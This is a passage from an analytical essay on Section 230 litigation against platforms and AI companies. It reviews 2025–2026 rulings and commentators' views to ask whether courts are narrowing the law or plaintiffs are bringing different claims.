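| Oct. 2026 | xAI's suit against Minnesota | Eighth Circuit | No | Ban paused during the appeal | — |
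| Nov. 2026 | *Patterson v. Meta* | New York Court of Appeals | Yes | Companies won, mostly on causation | — |

These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, but they are useful for testing explanations. In six of them, the main decision was whether Section 230 applied. Companies won four of the six and lost *Anderson* and *Bouck*.

None of the opinions is known to rely on a pending bill. Judges who discussed Congress usually meant the Congress that passed Section 230, and pending bills carry little legal weight. Judge Keenan acknowledged public concern about algorithms in *M.P.* and still ruled for Meta. The judge in Minnesota did give weight to a recent vote, but he was deciding whether to suspend a state law, and nobody had raised Section 230. Silence in an opinion proves little, since a judge who felt political pressure would be unlikely to say so. Still, if the pressure worked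 by persuading judges, some of its arguments should appear in their reasoning. They do appear in Judge Matey's concurrence in *Anderson*, which borrows heavily from a veteran of the 2020 campaign, but the majority did not adopt that reasoning.

Companies raised Section 230 in every case that was only about other people's posts or ads. In the cases about content that the company's own AI allegedly made, only Meta raised it, in *Bouck*. OpenAI has since listed the defense in *Raine*, but the court has not ruled on it.

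### The statute's words, the pleadings and distrust of AI

The wording of Section 230 explains most of these results. Because of the words "another" and "in part," a company should win if its software ranks or targets other people's posts and lose if its software writes the content. Five of the six rulings on the defense fit this pattern. The exception is *Anderson*, which depended on the Supreme Court's First Amendment decision in *Moody*.

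The precedent Seeborg needed was also old, since the Ninth Circuit adopted the material contribution test in *Roommates.com* in 2008, ten years before FOSTA. In 2023, the California Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Liapes v. Facebook*, a case that did not involve generative AI. As Quinn Emanuel describes it, the court held that Section 230 did not bar a discrimination claim because Facebook's ad-delivery software had allegedly made discriminatory decisions of its own.

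How plaintiffs frame their claims matters almost as much. Rice's *Abolishing the Communications Decency Act* (2021) studied state and federal rulings and found that judges were more likely to accept the defense against tort claims than against contract claims, as one would expect from *Barnes*. Plaintiffs' lawyers had adapted by early 2023, when Bloomberg Law's *Product Claims Spike as SCOTUS Ponders Section 230 Fix* (2023) reported a surge in product claims against platforms.

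In April 2026 internetcases reported on two rulings about Meta in about two weeks. The first held that Section 230 did not bar claims that Meta's services were addictive. In the second, *Doe v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta against two members of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, who alleged that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred against them. The political climate did not change in those two weeks, but the claims differed. A suit over addiction can be about the app itself, while a suit over amplified hatred depends on what users posted.

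But judges sometimes disagree about very similar claims. McBrien (2024), in *Design-Based Lawsuits Against Platform Companies Reveal Fault Lines*, found that courts hearing similar suits by states against Meta were interpreting Section 230 differently. Judges have also disagreed about contract claims over scam ads. In September 2025 a judge in the Northern District of California let users sue Meta in *Calise* for breaking what the judge considered a promise to "take appropriate action" against fraud. Six months later Seeborg, in the same court, found no specific promise in the terms that the *Bouck* and *Suddeth* plaintiffs cited. Differences in Meta's wording may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

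Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, suspects that Meta simply "lost the narrative battle before the judge" in *Calise*. The plaintiffs alleged that the company courted scam advertisers and told employees to ignore accounts it knew were fraudulent. A judge who has read years of bad publicity about Meta may find those allegations easier to believe. This is probably the most realistic way for public opinion to affect a motion to dismiss, since it would influence how the judge reads the allegations but not the statute.

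Judges may also distrust AI in general, regardless of what Congress does. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter raise this possibility about *Bouck*, and Judge Conway's refusal in *Garcia* to treat chatbot output as speech is consistent with it. But Cason ruled for OpenAI on every ground in *Walters*, and the Eighth Circuit paused Minnesota's ban at xAI's request. *Suddeth* also involved automated targeting, and Seeborg was not troubled by it.

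When a company's model wrote the harmful sentence, it is hard to tell whether a court ruled against the company because of the statute's wording or because of distrust of AI, since we would expect the company to lose either way. An AI summary that closely follows its source would be a better test, because the wording gives the company a serious argument that a judge who distrusted AI might reject. No court has ruled on such a summary under Section 230.

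*Bouck* and *Suddeth* provide the clearest comparison. Seeborg ruled on the Section 230 defense in both on March 24, 2026, six days after the Senate hearing on the law. The results followed what the plaintiffs alleged about who had made the ads. If hostility to the law had made him unwilling to apply it, Meta should have lost both rulings. Even in *Bouck*, he wrote that it would be "enough to disrobe Meta of Section 230 immunity" only if the evidence supported those allegations, in a passage that the law firm Finnegan quotes.

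The comparison shows that politics didn't cause the difference between the two rulings, but politics could still have made Seeborg somewhat stricter in both. A judge in a friendlier climate might have noticed that the investors never identified which false statements the AI wrote, and might have accepted the defense in *Bouck* too. The 2008 precedent makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. If judges had become much stricter in general, though, Meta should also be losing ordinary cases about users' posts, but it won *M.P.*, *Suddeth* and *Doe*.

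### A retreat, or different claims?

Several experienced observers think courts are abandoning Section 230. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), writes that over three or four years judges have "chipped away so steadily at the law" that much of its usefulness is gone. In his account, the courts did this damage while Congress talked about repeal. He blames the August ruling in *California v. Meta* on the panel's mistaken history of the statute and its dismissal of the court's own earlier language. He does not accuse the judges of giving in to Congress.

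Goldman titled a 2024 collection of platform defeats *Five Decisions Illustrate How Section 230 Is Fading Fast*. He is especially worried about the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *Calise*, which lets plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by identifying a duty supposedly unrelated to other people's content. After the trial judge applied *Calise* to scam ads, Goldman wrote that "Section 230 may never recover." In January 2026 the judge gave Meta permission to ask for an early appeal, so the Ninth Circuit may get a chance to limit the damage.

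Calvert's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (2026) comes closest to a political account. He warns that the Supreme Court may take up the issue "just as public antipathy, lawsuits, and legislation batter platforms." But he treats the politics as background and examines the courts' legal reasons. The *Anderson* majority relied on *Moody*, while Judges Berzon and Nelson, in their *Doe v. Meta* concurrences, relied on the traditional meaning of "publisher." Calvert thinks both arguments are wrong, and that a platform can have a First Amendment right to arrange posts and still be protected as the publisher of each one.

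The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees the AI cases as a shift in plaintiffs' claims toward product design, negligence and ordinary defamation, "not a narrowing of Section 230's scope." Its clients benefit from a reading that leaves the law intact, and the firm was wrong about what Conway decided in *Garcia*. But the table supports its larger point, since most of the AI companies won or lost on grounds unrelated to Section 230.

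The two sides are mostly talking about different cases. Masnick, Goldman and Calvert are describing suits over users' posts, ads and app design, where some judges have become less generous to platforms. Quinn Emanuel is describing suits over chatbots, where courts had no earlier protection to narrow. But the kinds of claims plaintiffs bring depend partly on what judges will accept. A lawyer today might plead the facts of the failed 2008 suit against MySpace as a design claim and, in some courts, survive a motion to dismiss.

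The shift also happened because platforms changed what they do. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, told the Daily Journal that he began to worry around 2015, when platforms started using Section 230 to defend algorithms that targeted content at particular users. The statute had not changed, but companies were asking judges to apply it to their own design decisions as well as to other people's posts. A company that claims the protection for a chatbot's answer goes further, because there may be no other person's post involved.
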